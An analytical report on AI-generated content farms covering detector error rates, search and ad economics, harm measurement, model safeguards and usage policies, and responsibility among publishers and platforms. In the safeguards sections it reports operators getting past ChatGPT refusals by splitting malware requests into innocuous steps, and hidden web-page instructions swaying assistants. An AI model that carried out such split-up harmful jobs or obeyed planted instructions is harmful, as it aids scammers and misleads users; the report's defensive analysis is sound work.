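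NewsGuard counts only AI content farms, which it defines as sites where a substantial part of the content comes from AI, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. Software finds the candidates and analysts check them. NewsGuard counted 49 such sites in 2023 and 3,006 in March 2026, when the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Part of the growth may come from better searching, because NewsGuard announced the latest figure together with a new automated detection system. Manach's list has more than 15,000 sites in French alone, which shows how much such totals depend on who searches and what they count.

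NewsGuard links 358 of the sites it tracks, or 12%, to a pro-Russian influence operation called Storm-1516. Those sites are part of a planned campaign rather than the work of publishers who arrived at the same tactic independently.

### What detector errors do to the figures

Detectors mostly work in one of two ways. Open Pangram is a trained classifier, which learns from examples labeled as human or AI writing. Binoculars, the detector that He and colleagues used, needs no labeled examples. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and AI text tends to consist of probable words. Binoculars compares how improbable a text is according to one model with how improbable a second model's predictions for the same passage are. This method can misclassify famous texts. He and colleagues' system classified a site that hosts the Bible as AI-written, probably because the Bible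 appears so often in language models' training data that they assign its words high probabilities.

To see how errors affect a total, let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*),

which gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Wrongly flagged human text matters most when AI text is rare. If 50 of 1,000 sites are AI-written, and a detector catches all 50 but also flags 1% of the others, about one in six flagged sites is human-written. Missed AI pages matter more as AI text becomes more common. A detector that catches 72.5% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones overestimates the share of AI pages if the true share is below about 3.5%, and underestimates it if the true share is higher.

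Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably almost all by mistake. In benchmark tests used by Visokay and colleagues, the same detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English texts, although at a different threshold. Correcting for these two error rates raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, still far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues report for pages in English. The true share in Pew's sample could be 33% only if its detector caught just 28% or so of AI pages. This seems unlikely, because Pew got similar totals when it ran a more accurate commercial detector on 62,370 of its pages.

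The two teams may have counted different sets of pages. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard text, then dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters left, which excluded 42% of the pages Common Crawl had saved. Pew describes no such cutoff. If Pew kept short pages, which are unlikely to count as AI-written, its percentage would be lower, but the published figures don't show whether this is enough to explain the gap. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the share of English web pages with AI text could reasonably be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

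Visokay and colleagues' correction for false alarms was also large. Their version of the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They then ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 of these old pages, and it flagged only two. Almost all the earlier flags were therefore errors, often caused by a site's template. Without a correction, these errors would have made it seem that the web already contained a lot of AI text in 2019.

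Newer language models make the opposite error, missing AI-made sites, more common. In September 2026, the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder. He and colleagues generated 67 sites with the new version, and their system recognized none of them, although it had caught nearly all the sites they made with the old one. The system also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught all 67 Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as minimums. The share of AI sites in their data dipped in late 2025, and they suspect the cause was publishers moving to models that Binoculars can't detect.

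Pangram's detectors also produced the results for Pew, NewsGuard, Dolezal and colleagues, and much of the study by Visokay and colleagues. Any error these detectors share would affect all four counts. Pangram gave two of the academic teams free or subsidized access, although both say the company had no part in their decisions. The result from He and colleagues is useful partly because it comes from a different kind of detector.

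### What people see and open

AI text is less common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages at the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, compared with 27.5% at the least central, such as those of dog walkers, roofers and hair salons. The central sites hold about 4% of pages, but someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time there, and so would see less AI text than a random sample of pages contains. However, people mostly reach pages through feeds and search engines, which can show AI pages more or less often regardless of which sites link to them.

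In 2025, Bing ranked mostly AI-written sites almost as high as other sites. He and colleagues used 10,000 article titles from the how-to site wikiHow as search queries. For 44% of them, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly AI-written site. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-written. These had a median position of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. The 13.6% isn't directly comparable with the 20.9% for new sites, because search results include many older ones. Graphite's article study suggests instead that AI articles do poorly in search and that publishers therefore stopped increasing their share. That is a hypothesis about why the share leveled off, whereas He and colleagues measured search positions, though only on Bing and only for how-to questions.

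*AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that the ad-measurement company DoubleVerify recorded 184 million ad requests from low-quality AI pages in January 2026 and 834 million in September, about 4.5 times as many. A site sends an ad request when it has a space to fill. One page can send several, and some go unfilled, so the number of requests is not the number of readers or paid ads. For example, if each page view produced ten requests, 834 million requests would mean about 83 million page views. The increase also doesn't show that AI pages are taking a larger share of advertising, because that would require the total for all websites.

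DoubleVerify sells tools that help advertisers avoid such pages, so it benefits when the problem looks large. It also has reason to keep improving its detection, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

DoubleVerify's data also suggest that the market is getting crowded. The number of low-quality AI sites more than quintupled from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by about a fifth or more, which fits what the French operators told Manach.

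Figures for what people open are smaller. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that use pictures of AI-generated women to lure people to pages full of ads, known as "made for advertising" (MFA) sites. The networks received over 2 million visits a month in early 2026. DoubleVerify estimated that one of them could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is a good income for a small operator but a tiny part of online advertising.

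DoubleVerify also found more than 40 British sports sites that published invented quotes from real athletes, and estimated that the sites had reached hundreds of thousands of fans. That estimate includes people reached through fan pages on social media, so it is closer to the number who were shown the content than the number who read it.

Some sites, like the French link farms, don't need readers. He and colleagues found 32 nearly identical AI-written sites that had no ads or affiliate links, and all of them linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian link-selling network. These sites add to the amount of AI-made content, and perhaps to the harm done to search results, but people read almost none of their articles.

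The page and site percentages cover only the open web. Common Crawl doesn't reach posts behind logins or inside apps, and Visokay and colleagues also left out short posts, so their 24% isn't an estimate for TikTok, YouTube or a music service.

### A marketplace where AI items hardly sell

CGTrader is an online marketplace where game developers, film editors and people with 3D printers buy digital models. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, cites figures from the company and from 404 Media's reporting that AI-generated items make up one in six models on the site but bring in $1 of every $90 in revenue. The average model made without AI therefore earns almost 18 times as much as the average AI-generated one.

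In a company survey, 20% of customers said they had tried AI models and found them not good enough. Only 4% of those who buy models for 3D printing said that AI works well. A flaw that is invisible on a screen can ruin a printed object, so these customers soon notice a bad model. They have also spent their own money on it, while a content farm's readers lose only a little time.

The revenue figure may understate how popular the AI-made models are. Sellers may charge less for them, which would make their share of purchases larger than their share of revenue. Newer items may also have had less time to attract buyers and reviews. CGTrader has an interest in assuring its established sellers and customers that human work keeps its value.

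According to CGTrader's figures, human creators there have lost at most about 1.1% of revenue directly to AI models, assuming every dollar spent on an AI model would otherwise have gone to a human-made one. This leaves out sales lost because customers now generate their own models or because creators' work has become harder to find. The company notes that AI uploads are growing faster than purchases, which makes search and ranking more important.

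The uploads may continue even if sales are low, because a few buyers can cover the cost of many AI models, just as a few popular articles can cover the costs of a content farm. The direct harm to buyers is small, but the cumulative harm could keep growing.

### Attempts to measure harm

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, rates the potential harm of 112 false or misleading items from January 2025 to March 2026, including AI videos, fabricated audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots. The raters judged that 94 items gave people a substantially false understanding and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They also judged that 46 had a substantial potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as violence, damage to health or money lost to a scam, while the other 66 had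 little or no such potential.

These ratings don't measure how often the harm occurred. Full Fact also began with misinformation, so we can't use its figures to estimate what share of all AI content is dangerous. Some of the items were chatbot errors, which can happen without competition between publishers.

Full Fact's method covers the harm from a single item and what that item adds to the effect of repeated exposure, which roughly matches the distinction between per-use and cumulative harm. Full Fact identified 39 possible outcomes that could affect a large part of society, for example through political attitudes or climate policy, and eight that could affect individuals whatever group they belong to. The individual harms are easier to confirm because there is often direct evidence, such as a bank statement showing money lost to a scam, while a change in political attitudes can have many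 causes.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web got worse as AI text spread. They didn't find a significant increase in factual errors, but their test was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate one. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month.

They did find that AI-written or AI-assisted sites resembled each other more in meaning. The average similarity between two such sites was 0.070, compared with 0.053 between two other sites, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The AI sites also scored about twice as high for positive language. This may be partly because of who uses AI. He and colleagues found that mostly AI-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do, and a roofing company tends to describe its own work positively whoever writes the text.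 A fairer test would compare AI and human pages with the same subject and purpose.

The public is more pessimistic than these measurements suggest. In Dolezal and colleagues' survey, 83% of Americans agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing, but the team found no significant loss of variety in style. Its measure was crude, since it only compared which three-character sequences two texts shared, and readers may notice a sameness that it misses.

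Answers also varied with people's general view of AI. Among respondents who took a side, 91% of those with an unfavorable view of AI agreed with the negative statements about AI text online, compared with 71% of everyone else. A survey like this can't show whether encountering AI content made anyone less trusting. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to feeds with more or less AI content and compare their trust in accurate news weeks later.

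The evidence on search quality has a similar gap. A study by He and colleagues showed that mostly AI-written sites rank almost as high as others, but it didn't test whether those sites answered questions worse. Bevendorff and colleagues' study of product reviews gave mixed results and ended in 2023, before most of the growth in AI text.

### Competition or cheap production

Even a well-measured harm might not come from competition. If misleading articles become more common after AI tools arrive, a publisher with no rivals might also be filling its site with unchecked text, because writing has become much cheaper and checking hasn't. Competition causes only the part of the increase that arises because publishers fear losing their audience to each other. The number of misleading articles can't separate the two explanations, since both predict an increase, so the share of articles that mislead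 is more informative.

A researcher could compare subjects that few publishers cover with subjects that many cover. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share of articles that mislead | Before AI tools | After AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with few publishers | 5% | 8% |
| Subjects with many publishers | 5% | 15% |

Both groups of publishers got the same tools, so cheap production would account for a rise of about 3 percentage points in each. The other 7 points in the crowded subjects would be evidence that competition also contributed. The study of German gas stations made a similar comparison and found that pricing software raised margins only at stations with a local competitor.

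The comparison works only if the two kinds of subject would otherwise have changed in the same way. They might not have, because a subject like weight loss attracts many dishonest people as well as many publishers. A sudden change from outside would give better evidence. For example, a platform might start paying creators in a new country. Thousands of new publishers would then compete with established ones elsewhere, whose own pay stays the same. Researchers could check whether the established publishers' headlines became more misleading.

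Such a study would also have to count owners instead of sites. He and colleagues found 18 AI-written sites that probably have one owner, because they shared an advertising account, though they look like competitors. Each site covered a narrow topic, such as eggs, under an invented author's name, and together they had published over 290,000 posts. Among sites with advertising accounts, 17% of the mostly AI-written ones shared an account with another site, about twice the rate for other sites.

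The existing evidence points more clearly to money than to rivalry as a reason for publishing AI text, and a publisher can want money without having rivals. He et al. identified a clear financial incentive at 80% of the mostly AI-written sites in their Common Crawl data, compared with 60% of other sites. Among sites that Bing returned, the rates were similar. Dolezal et al. also attribute the spread of AI text largely to economic incentives, but they didn't test this by comparing publishers under different incentives.

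Google can run the comparison more easily than outside researchers can. It pays the sites that use AdSense, so it can see which ones share an owner. It also chooses the articles in Discover, so it can see how many publishers were competing for each place. Outsiders have to infer this from account numbers in a site's code and whatever appears in their own feeds.

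## What safeguards inside a model can and cannot do

Unlike Google and outside researchers, AI developers can see what content farms ask a model to write. But they can learn very little from a single request. "Rewrite this article in 600 words" could come from a student, a newsroom or a content farm, and a good response would be the same for all three.

Model-level safeguards are protections that a developer applies to a model or its use, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans. Refusals work best against per-use harm, because the request often contains the evidence. If a seller asks for a page claiming that a supplement cures diabetes, the claim is false whoever the seller is. Individual requests contain no such evidence of cumulative harm. The two-hundredth article on car insurance is no worse than the first, and the model usually has no access to the other 199, let alone to the thousands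 that other publishers ordered elsewhere. If one in a hundred rewriting requests came from a content farm, a model that refused all rewriting requests would turn down 99 ordinary ones for each one from a farm.

### Missing context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general argument on this difficulty in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only remind an employee of an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link. The attacker doesn't show the model that page, so the model could be sure of never writing a phishing email only if it refused to write any emails.

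Disinformation works in a similar way. Someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. A model that never wrote a false sentence would have done little to prevent that increase.

*AI safety is not a model property* argues that defenses against misuse belong mainly at the point where attackers use the output. An email scanner or a list of malicious web addresses can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. The paper allows some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and it still sees some value in training models to refuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, is closer to this position than its title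 suggests. It argues that some measures do make sense inside the model and that blanket statements either way don't help.

The argument has weakened somewhat since 2024, because people now give AI agents much larger jobs. An agent asked to set up a hundred sites, invent a staff of journalists and fill the sites with articles has most of the missing context. An operator can still hide that context by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces. Russian-language operators did this with malware: after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests, they asked it for code step by step, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

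If someone paid $200 a day splits the job by hand for 500 articles a day, that adds 40 cents to the two-cent cost of generating each article. At the earlier rate of $5 per thousand views, an article then breaks even at 84 views instead of 4. But a simple script could split the job for almost nothing, so this obstacle would mostly stop operators who can't write or buy one.

### What refusals do to discovery

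In the earlier example of parallel search, 20,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, gave an 86% chance that somebody would find a profitable and harmful tactic. Suppose refusals stop nine out of ten of the attempts that would have succeeded. The chance per attempt falls to 1 in 100,000, and the chance that somebody succeeds becomes

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18%.

That is a large improvement, but it applies to only one round of attempts. The chance that ten such rounds all fail is about 14%, so after ten rounds the chance of a discovery is back at 86%. On average, the first discovery takes 5.5 rounds with refusals and 1.2 without them. If a round lasts a month, refusals delay the first discovery by an average of a little over four months.

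A four-month delay can help a lot if somebody uses the time. If a platform needs three months to fix the weakness that the tactic exploits, the chance that someone finds the tactic before the fix is ready is 45% with refusals and more than 99% without them. Delay also helps when the danger is tied to a date, such as an election. It helps much less when nobody is working on a fix, or when the weakness is permanent, like people's tendency to click on frightening headlines.

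Refusals can slow copying as well. A tactic that earned 1.2 times as much as the alternative took 26 rounds to go from 1% of the market to half. If refusals make the tactic more laborious and reduce that ratio to 1.1, it takes 49, and if the ratio falls below 1, the tactic's market share shrinks. This works only if the model recognizes the copies. A request for a fake doctor's endorsement is easy to recognize, but a request for a livelier headline looks the same whether or not the article supports the headline.

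### When users turn to another model

The calculation assumes that every attempt meets the same refusals. In practice, people can choose a rival's model or run an open-weight one on their own computers. The table shows the same 20,000 attempts when some of them go to models that refuse nothing.

| Share of attempts on models without refusals | Chance of a discovery in one round |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
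| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 86% |

Perfect refusals wouldn't remove the problem. If the careful developers blocked every harmful attempt by their own users and 10% of attempts went elsewhere, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of those 2,000 attempts succeeded. Whoever found the strategy could then sell a course teaching it to everyone else.

A model's refusal may do little to stop a determined organization. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user later had ChatGPT edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run AI models, especially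 Chinese ones.

OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that the groups it disrupts increasingly seem to use several models. A probably Russian operation that had returned after an earlier disruption used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video generators. Similarly, El and Zou trained open-weight models for the election task that OpenAI's fine-tuning service had rejected.

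People don't always switch models so readily, though. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons about American data centers, tariffs and technology policy. They had Chinese models available, and they had to disguise their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. OpenAI couldn't determine why they used ChatGPT anyway. If they thought it was better, losing it would have hindered them, even if they could carry on with another model.

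### Defaults and careless users

Safeguards are more likely to work on less determined people. A few developers supply most users, including beginners who learn from courses like the Sri Lankan academy's. When a developer changes a popular model's default behavior, the change reaches everyone who uses that model at once, and most of them have no particular reason to look for a different one.

Manach distinguishes French operators who publish falsehoods knowingly from those who publish whatever the model makes up. Suppose 1,000 publishers each request an article about a supplement. Fifty want a false claim, and the other 950 publish their draft without checking it. If 10% of ordinary drafts contain an invented health claim, the careless publishers put out 95 false articles, nearly twice as many as the deliberate publishers do. Reducing the error rate to 1% would prevent about 85 of those 95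 without requiring the model to refuse anyone.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real proportions of careless and deliberate publishers. Careless publishers don't benefit from the errors the way deliberate ones do. A page about a supplement may earn just as much without the invented claim, so its publisher may lose nothing when the model becomes more accurate. Competition works against greater accuracy only if the invented details attract more readers, as celebrity names and specific numbers did in Kuaishou's notifications.

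### Patterns across accounts

A developer that keeps records can also examine the hundreds of requests an account may have made, which together reveal more about its purpose than any one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider this far easier than building safety into a model. Investigators can also work backwards from a campaign that has already appeared on social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that by connecting accounts and patterns of behavior, the company sometimes found links between activities on different platforms that had seemed unrelated.

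This could work well against the French content farms, because a small number of operators launched most of the sites. If they all used one company's models, that company would have to identify a few hundred customers instead of judging millions of articles. An operator who orders 500 rewrites a day, each with a different invented byline, is easy to distinguish from a student who might ask for five a week.

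High request volume alone isn't enough to identify a content farm, because translation services and news agencies also send thousands of requests. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million customers run content farms, and its monitoring catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 farms and 9,990 other customers, so about one flagged account in 12 would belong to a farm. Someone would have to check the flagged accounts before banning any of them. Operators can also divide their requests among several accounts, and nobody keeps central records of what people do with an open-weight model.

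Developers don't have to find every case themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian group that began with a lead from WhatsApp. WhatsApp can see how a scam reaches its victims, while OpenAI can see how the scammers write their material. Evidence of a content farm is also split between companies, with its requests at an AI company and its traffic and advertising accounts at Google.

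### What the developers prohibit

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, updated their rules in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but have no rule specifically about content farms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. It prohibits fake reviews, networks of websites that hide a common source, and attempts to influence search engines or AI systems by planting material that misrepresents its origin. It also prohibits customers from selling such services.

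| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Fake reviews | Covered by the ban on deceit | Prohibited by name |
| A hundred sites that pose as independent | Covered by the ban on deceit | Prohibited by name |
| Huge numbers of accurate, properly credited articles on one openly owned site | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The last row is the difficult one. French operators who invent journalists and hide their networks plainly break Anthropic's rules. A publisher who fills a single site with repetitive but honest articles may break none, unless Anthropic counts the articles as spam, which neither policy defines. Anthropic also says its rules don't categorically prohibit any line of business. The policies, like refusals, therefore cover deception much better than clutter.

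*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the previous version of Anthropic's policy treated automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, which required human review and a disclosure that AI was involved. The new version drops this category. Human review would have slowed down the publisher in the last row of the table, assuming the publisher obeyed the rule and Anthropic could check.

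Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) brings together existing rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites that had been scattered across the policy. Anthropic made the change after state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of these accounts and sites. It also prohibits using AI agents for click farming or manipulating traffic figures, and OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits using ChatGPT agent for spam or deception.

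Anthropic can now also act sooner. Rijo notes that the old text allowed it to restrict customers if it learned of a violation, and the new text allows it to do so if it suspects one. Patterns of use rarely prove what a customer intends, so the lower threshold makes them more useful, but it also makes mistakes more likely if most flagged accounts are innocent. The company also added warnings and limits to its list of responses, and a warning does less damage to an innocent customer than a suspension.

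Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications, according to its list of past policy changes. In early 2021, it also disallowed generators of tweets and Instagram posts. Registration told OpenAI in advance what an application was for, which supplied some of the context that a single request lacks, but only if developers described their applications honestly. The company then switched to a combination of automated and manual monitoring.

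### Whom they have banned

The closest published case to a content farm is in OpenAI's February 2026 report, though it was a coordinated operation, not the work of independent actors. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin, and called the group a "content farm". The accounts were used to translate and write material for Rybar's own channels, and apparently for other X and Telegram accounts with no visible connection to it. Some of the short comments appeared under accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world.

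The same is true of most published cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) lists ten, including fake job applicants, hackers, covert political campaigns and a scam. Operation "Uncle Spam", the only one with "spam" in its name, was a covert influence operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) groups its cases under seven headings, none of which is spam or content farming. Anthropic describes these as its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so it may ban many ordinary spammers without writing about them.

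Google's measures against Outsider Enterprise worked outside the model, although the group's instructions reportedly relied on Gemini.

A banned operator may also manage easily without the model. If its accounts are popular, it could lose access to ChatGPT and keep most of its audience. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them, and it considers targeted advertising a key reason why one romance scam reached its victims. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its model wasn't decisive, but comparing posts from one batch is a reasonable test because they came from the same operator and model.

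### The argument for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan extend the 2024 argument from individual misuse to society as a whole. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping those models out of the wrong hands or on making every one of them behave well. They favor combining many kinds of defense, including alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and societal resilience, which they call the most neglected.

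In content markets, a resilient defense would keep working even if one developer's safeguards failed or an operator changed models. The email scanner in the phishing example has this property. Kapoor and colleagues present resilience as a priority for their new research organization, STABL, so the essay is better evidence of where they think effort should go than of which defenses work. Refusals are still useful alongside resilient defenses. When a platform needs three months to repair a weakness, the repair and the refusals together are worth more than either alone.

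### Assistants as readers

AI models read web pages as well as write them, and developers can also protect them from manipulation as they read. If an assistant ignores hidden instructions, discounts unsupported claims and recognizes when one owner runs a network of sites, manipulation earns less for everyone who tries it. These defenses apply whether ChatGPT, an open-weight model or a person wrote the page, because the assistant judges the page itself.

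Suppose a manipulated page costs two cents and would earn 50 cents if every assistant trusted it. If assistants ignore it 90% of the time, it still earns five cents on average, which is a profit. It loses money only if they ignore it more than 96% of the time. But the operator could spend the same two cents on an honest page. If that page earns ten cents, it becomes the better choice once assistants ignore the manipulated page more than 80% of the time. An assistant that rewards good pages can therefore discourage manipulation with a less accurate filter, which supports Xu and colleagues' proposal to reward useful edits.

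Developers also have a stronger commercial reason to protect readers than to turn away writers. A company that bans a content farm loses a paying customer, possibly to a competitor. If its assistant ignores the farm's pages instead, its other users get better answers and have more reason to stay.

OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The company based this on its own internal signals. The comparison counts uses, so it can't show how many people avoided losing money. It also treats all uses equally, although a scammer may produce messages for hundreds of victims in one conversation and a person who checks a suspicious message protects only themselves.

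In tests, assistants differ in how well they resist manipulation, and their resistance changes over time. Hidden instructions swayed Bing's chatbot. When Claude 3 Opus encountered several hidden instructions at once, it often recommended nothing, which protected shoppers from bad advice but left them without a recommendation. Attackers can test an assistant as often as they like, so the formula for parallel search applies to them too, and they try again after each new defense.

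Models have more trouble filtering out clutter than false claims. Many of the content-farm pages that a language model ranked for Yu and colleagues contained the right answer, so the model had little basis for ranking them lower. Unlike a model that writes articles one at a time, an assistant can compare ten near-identical pages and look for the reporting they all repeat. But Druck and Smith found that a model was more likely to cite articles based on its own earlier answers, and an assistant's developer would have to correct for that tendency.

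Better assistants also can't protect people who don't use them. A publisher earns ad revenue as soon as someone opens its frightening story in Google Discover, even if an assistant would have recognized the story as false.

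## Who is responsible when no one intended the outcome

A publisher posted a false story that banknotes would disappear from France, and Google Discover recommended it to readers. An AI model may well have invented the details, and advertising made such stories profitable. Each party could blame the others, and the feed could fill with false stories even if none of them wanted that.

### The chain of actors

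The table compares the actors by what they can know, what they gain and what they can change. An ad exchange is a marketplace where software compares bids for ad space.

| Actor | Can know | Gains | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether its own pages are true | Ad money, commissions, link sales | Its own sites |
| Tool vendor | What customers make with its templates | Subscriptions | One tool, which customers can replace |
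| Model developer | Requests across many accounts, but rarely what happens to the output | Usage fees | Default behavior for all its users |
| Platform | What people see and open | Attention and ad revenue | How many visitors any page gets |
| Ad exchange | Which sites share an account, and what they earn | A cut of each sale | Which sites get paid |
| Advertiser | Often not even where its ads ran | Cheap views, some of them worthless | Its own budget |
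| Regulator | Complaints, and documents it can demand | Nothing directly | The rules for everyone, slowly |

The operator is in the best position to know that a story is false but has little power over the outcome, because it controls only a tiny part of the feed. Advertisers supply much of the money, yet brands probably didn't know their ads were appearing on content farms. Platforms rank high in all three columns, and Google appears in several rows because it runs Discover, sells ads through AdSense and develops Gemini.

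### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed and knew. He objected that blaming only the person at the top excuses subordinates who knew what they were doing, and that blaming everyone in the organization equally treats an official who objected like one who gave the order.

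The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later defined the problem more exactly as one in which a group is responsible for a harm but no individual member is. On their account, we can blame a person who is capable of moral choice, contributed to the harm, knew or should have known about it, acted freely and did something wrong. Consider a publisher who posts 200 accurate articles about car insurance. The publisher acts freely and can probably guess that search results are getting worse. But the contribution is tiny, and it is hard to say which article was wrong to post.

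This definition suits a company better than a market. Three hundred publishers who have never met can't decide together to stop, so it is doubtful that they are responsible even as a group. Van de Poel and colleagues also distinguish blame for past harm from a duty to make something turn out well. A lifeguard has such a duty before anyone is in trouble. For the state of a whole news feed, this kind of duty is easier to assign than blame, because it can go to whoever has the power to change the feed.

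### "If I stop, someone else takes my place"

Suppose 300 content farms have published pages about car insurance, and all of them rank above the best honest guide. The results page has ten places. If the farm in fourth place withdraws, the farm in eleventh moves onto the page, and readers still don't see the guide. The guide appears only after 291 farms have withdrawn. Any one of the 300 can truthfully claim that withdrawing alone would change nothing for readers.

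The excuse that someone else would take an actor's place is weaker when each use causes harm. If the fourth-ranked page recommends a false cure for diabetes and the eleventh is merely dull, withdrawing the fourth protects people. The excuse also depends on there being a substitute, and a publisher that reaches millions of people under a trusted old name may not have one.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases a thousand victims' pain by an amount too small to notice. Together, the torturers cause agony. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it harms nobody by itself. An operator therefore can't defend a farm just by showing that withdrawing it would make no difference.

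It is harder to say which acts belong to the set that does harm when other farms would replace any that dropped out. Parfit identifies the group that does harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. The ten farms on the results page aren't such a group, because the next ten would replace them. The honest guide would reach the page only if 291 farms acted differently, and any 291 would do. By this definition, a farm in 150th place, which almost nobody visits, is as good a candidate for blame as the one at the top.

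Shelly Kagan's 2011 article *Do I Make a Difference?* looks at expected effects instead. If a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. On average, each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders. The same reasoning applies to the results page if, as far as an operator knows, every number of other farms from 0 to 299 is equally likely. The operator's page keeps an honest one out only if there are nine or fewer other farms. The chance of that is 10 in 300, which equals the operator's share of the harm when 300 farms fill ten places.

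But an operator who knows that there are 299 others can put the chance at zero. Kagan's argument then works only if the withdrawal matters in some other way. For example, if 5% of the pages ranked below the top ten are honest and a place on the results page brings 100,000 visits, withdrawing gives an average of 5,000 visitors something better to read.

Julia Nefsky objected that Kagan hadn't shown that every such case contains a trigger, or that the expected harm is always large enough to make the act wrong. She has also argued, against answers like Parfit's, that membership in a harmful group doesn't explain why a member should stop if stopping would help no one. In a 2017 article, she proposed that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference, as long as the result might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

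By Nefsky's test, withdrawing one farm does little good while the other 299 are certain to stay, because there is no real prospect of a better page. If Google has just cut payments and most operators are considering leaving, each withdrawal can help. A platform can therefore give operators a new reason to stop.

Google can't plausibly use the replacement excuse for its own results page. If it demotes all 300 farms, the honest guide appears, so its choice makes a difference by itself and the puzzles about tiny contributions don't arise. Most visits to the French AI news sites followed the use of a Google service, which weakens the argument that readers would find the farms without Google. A small ad exchange could use the excuse more convincingly, because a farm it rejects can sign up with a competitor.

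### Blaming the people who use the tools

US law mostly puts responsibility on the users of AI tools, and fake reviews illustrate the case for doing so. A seller who posts one knows that the customer doesn't exist, chooses to publish the review and keeps the profit. Punishing the seller also leaves the tool available to honest people.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Its rule against fake reviews took effect on October 21, 2024, and FTC (2024) confirms that the rule covers reviews written by AI. Businesses may not write, sell or buy reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. They also may not pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive.

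The FTC's rule on fake reviews holds different actors to different standards. A company that buys reviews is liable if it knew or should have known that they were fake. The FTC's staff give examples of warning signs, such as reviews that mention the wrong product. A retailer that merely hosts customers' reviews is exempt and has no duty to screen them. Several groups asked the FTC to add duties for review platforms, but it replied that these were outside the rule's scope. Consumers and competitors can't sue under the rule.

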